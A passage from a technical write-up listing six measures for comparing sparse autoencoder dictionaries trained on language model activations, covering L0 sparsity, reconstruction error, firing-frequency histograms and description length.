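Six items would settle most disputes over which of two designs is better. All except the first can be computed in a single pass over the same activations, so they add little compute to an evaluation. If one dictionary does better on every item, the choice of measure doesn't matter. If the ranking reverses on some item, we can tell from that item whether uneven activations, width or firing patterns are responsible.

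1. Match the reconstruction error and compare sparsity, instead of matching L0 and comparing error. Matching L0 favours whichever design L0 happens to flatter, and a researcher would have to train new dictionaries to match each further measure. The error tolerance that Ayonrinde and colleagues set serves the same purpose for description length. Few dictionaries will have exactly equal errors, so each design needs several values of L0 and a curve through them. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, suggests fitting a Hill curve, a formula from biology that levels off at extreme sparsity as the damage to the language model does. With one free constant it can fit as few as four dictionaries. With two, the constants have to be read together. In the post's example from the residual stream, Gated dictionaries were ahead by a factor of 2.7 on a simpler straight-line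 fit, but one constant of the two-constant fit differed by a factor of 6. Matching the error does not make the comparison safe at a very low L0, where a dictionary with the correct latents can lose.

2. Report L0 both at zero and above a stated threshold, with each activation multiplied by the length of its direction and the threshold given as a fraction of the typical input length. A large gap between the two counts reveals a tail of tiny activations. Researchers then have to measure the error again without that tail. Because the result depends on the threshold, as Hurley and Rickard object, it is worth trying a second value.

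3. Give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of L0 over tokens, and its standard deviation. The percentiles show whether a design has a low mean because most tokens use few latents or because all use a moderate number. The standard deviation enters the bound on how much error a varying count can save. Chaudhry and colleagues already log these four figures for all their single-number metrics. Start-of-text markers and padding should be left out, since they can form a separate group at either end.

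4. Report one effective count, such as $N_1$ on activation shares, computed for each token and then averaged. It is sensitive to unevenness among activations that are all above the threshold, which the second item misses. The order and the type of share should be fixed before the comparison, because otherwise a researcher could choose the version on which a favoured design wins. As the figures for TopK and AEN-SAE show, the report must also say whether the count is for single tokens or pooled over the dataset.

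5. Show the histogram of firing frequencies, both as a count of latents and weighted by each latent's contribution to L0. A single cut-off is not enough, since Gated dictionaries looked better at 10% but not at 1%. The size of the sample matters at the rare end. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, in which a latent that fires on one token in ten million would appear about once.

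6. Give the description length in bits, with the width, the precision of the values and the formula. This is the only item that charges a wide dictionary for having more latents to choose from. The precision should be the lowest that leaves the error almost unchanged, and the same for both dictionaries, since P and Q change places between 7 and 5 bits. If the widths are very different or the dataset is small, the total should include the bits for the dictionary itself.
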